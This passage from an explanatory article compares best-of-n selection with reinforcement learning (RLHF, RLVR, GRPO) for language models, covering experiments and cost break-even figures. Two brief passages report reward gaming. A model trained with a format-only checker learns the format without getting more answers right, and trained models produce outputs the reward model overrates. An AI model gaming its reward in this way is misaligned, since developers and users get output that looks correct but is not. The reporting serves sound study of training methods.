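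Repeating the process can imitate best-of-n for values of n too large to be practical for selection. Best-of-4 from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original, because the best of four group winners is the best of all 16 outputs. Five perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. In practice, imitation is imperfect, and repeated rounds amplify the reward model's mistakes, as a large n does. Collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model between rounds limits this amplification. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting RLHF into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by b·d·log k, if a and b stayed the same throughout.

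### Reinforcement learning on correctness labels

For mathematics and code, developers now commonly use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains without a learned reward model. The language model answers each training question several times, a program labels each answer correct or incorrect, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Developers may go through the same questions hundreds or thousands of times.

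A popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each output with the others for the same question:

advantage = (label − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight outputs are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right output then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the right outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. According to Lambert, many developers therefore keep only questions that the starting model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time.

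A finished log can supply the prompts for RLVR but not all the labels, because the model keeps writing new outputs during training. Checking those outputs requires reference answers or tests. Without them, the reward would have to come from a correctness classifier trained on the log, and the training would have the same weaknesses as RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats RLVR as a complement to RLHF, because automatic checks are less noisy than preferences but usually cover only a narrow part of quality.

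### What training can add

Selection can't find an answer that the model almost never gives, but training can make rare correct answers more common. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Given only the question, the untrained model was right 0.23% of the time, mostly because it kept writing without giving an answer. Best-of-n would need hundreds of outputs to find one correct answer. After 80 training steps, one run answered 8.9% of the questions correctly, having learned the answer format and then some arithmetic. Another run with the same settings reached only 1.3% because it had so few early successes to learn from.

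Training worked far better when the prompt included three solved examples, which raised accuracy before training to 18.3%. After training, the model answered 44.4% of questions correctly with one attempt at each. But on a separate set of questions, the untrained model answered 77.2% correctly at least once in 32 attempts. Training in this experiment may mostly have made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

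*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found almost no benefit from reinforcement learning once a model had learned from worked demonstrations. On tasks about diagnosing failed training runs, 60 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem, which could be chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. The model's remaining mistakes were mostly the same in every attempt, so GRPO had few differences between attempts to learn from. The study cost $8.69 in computing, so it is weak evidence about long training runs.

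Long training runs have produced much larger gains. Lambert credits them with the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write longer solutions and do better on new questions, including in some fields outside their training. Each training step starts from the updated model, so later steps can build on behaviour that the original model rarely showed. Better benchmark scores alone can't show how much of the improvement the original model could have matched with enough attempts.

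### The same faulty checker in both roles

The most direct recent comparison also comes from Hou, who used the same checkers to select among 32 outputs and to train with GRPO. Some checkers were randomly wrong 10% or 30% of the time, and another accepted any output in the right format, regardless of its answer. The "gain kept" columns show each improvement as a share of the improvement with a perfect checker.

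| Checker | Accuracy, best-of-32 | Gain kept | Accuracy after training | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts wrong | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts wrong | 28.7% | 14% | Not tested on the same questions | 61% and 83% |
| Checks only the format | 21.3% | About 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

The two figures after training come from separate runs. Without selection or training, accuracy was 20.9% on the questions used for selection and 18.3% on those used to test training. The 30% figures for training come from a third set of questions.

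Random errors hurt selection more because they lower its accuracy ceiling, while training averages over thousands of verdicts. With an error rate of ε, the average reward is

(1 − 2ε) · label + ε

A right answer still receives a higher reward on average than a wrong one, as long as ε is below 0.5. Hou argues that GRPO's rescaling and the optimiser's automatic step sizes cancel the change in scale. The rescaling alone cancels only part of it, since random errors also increase the standard deviation, but the small loss at 10% fits the general argument.

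Random errors are the easiest to average out. A learned reward model is more likely to repeat the same mistake, which makes it more like the format-only checker. The model trained with that checker learned to use the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy improved little. This study therefore doesn't show that training tolerates a poor correctness classifier.

Best-of-32 with the 10% checker still did better than training with a perfect one. However, it generated 32 times as many outputs, and its checker used reference answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have. The trained model needs reference answers only during training. The study tested one small model, with two runs per setting.

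### When training pays for itself

If an output costs g to generate and s to score, best-of-n costs (n − 1)g + ns more per query than a single output. Training at a one-off cost of T pays for itself after

T / [(n − 1)g + ns] queries

The extra cost is 6.4 cents for n = 4 and 31.6 cents for n = 16, at the earlier example's prices of 2 cents to generate an output and 0.1 cents to score it. For T, we can use the extended RLVR run behind Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Lambert reports that the run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That is about $226,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Lambert also says that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times as much computing as the final runs.

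| Training cost | Queries to break even, n = 4 | Queries to break even, n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only ($226,000) | 3.5 million | 0.7 million |
| Final run plus ten times as much for development ($2.5 million) | 39 million | 7.9 million |

A large chat service would pass these query counts quickly, while an internal tool with 1,000 queries a day would need almost two years to reach the smallest. The calculation holds only if one output from the trained model is as good as the best-of-n choice, which the owner has to test, and if outputs stay the same length. If training doubles their length and cost, as reasoning training might, the saving against best-of-4 falls from 6.4 to 4.4 cents per query. If the owner replaces the language model, the calculation starts again, because the new model needs its own training.

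Smaller jobs can use far less compute. All of Hou's runs together took about 100 GPU-hours. Choosing an instruction before generation costs a small fraction of a cent, so it barely affects the comparison.

### Which to use, and when to use both

Selection is the better starting point for an owner who can't change the weights, has too few queries to justify a training run, or expects to replace the model soon. It also suits a system where only some queries are important enough for extra outputs, since the owner can choose the number of outputs, n, for each query. Selection needs a model that already gives right answers fairly often and a classifier that recognises them.

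Training the language model makes more sense than selection when there are many queries, users can't wait for several outputs, and nearly every reply should change. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the natural choice when reliable answers or tests exist for the training questions but not for users' questions. RLHF suits qualities such as tone, which no program can check. Both methods need a model that already produces enough good outputs to learn from, so it may first have to be trained on demonstrations.

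Using both selection and reinforcement learning makes sense when a better answer justifies generating several outputs even after training. In a game, *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) added selection to an agent already trained with reinforcement learning and raised its average score from 32.09 to 36.21. The agent's own estimate of future reward, a by-product of training, served as the selector and did at least as well as GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning can also improve the selector. *AgentV-RL* (2026) rewarded a verifier for correct verdicts and then used it for best-of-n. With the version based on Qwen3-4B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.8% with 32 candidates to 79.0% with 128.

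Training the language model changes its mistakes, so an owner who combines the two methods should train it first, then label new outputs from it and use them to train and test the classifier. Training can also make the outputs more alike, which leaves a selector with less to choose from. In Hou's longer runs, a measure of the randomness in the model's word choices fell from 0.72 to about 0.11. The classifier shouldn't be the reward model from training, because the language model has already learned to write outputs that this reward model overrates.
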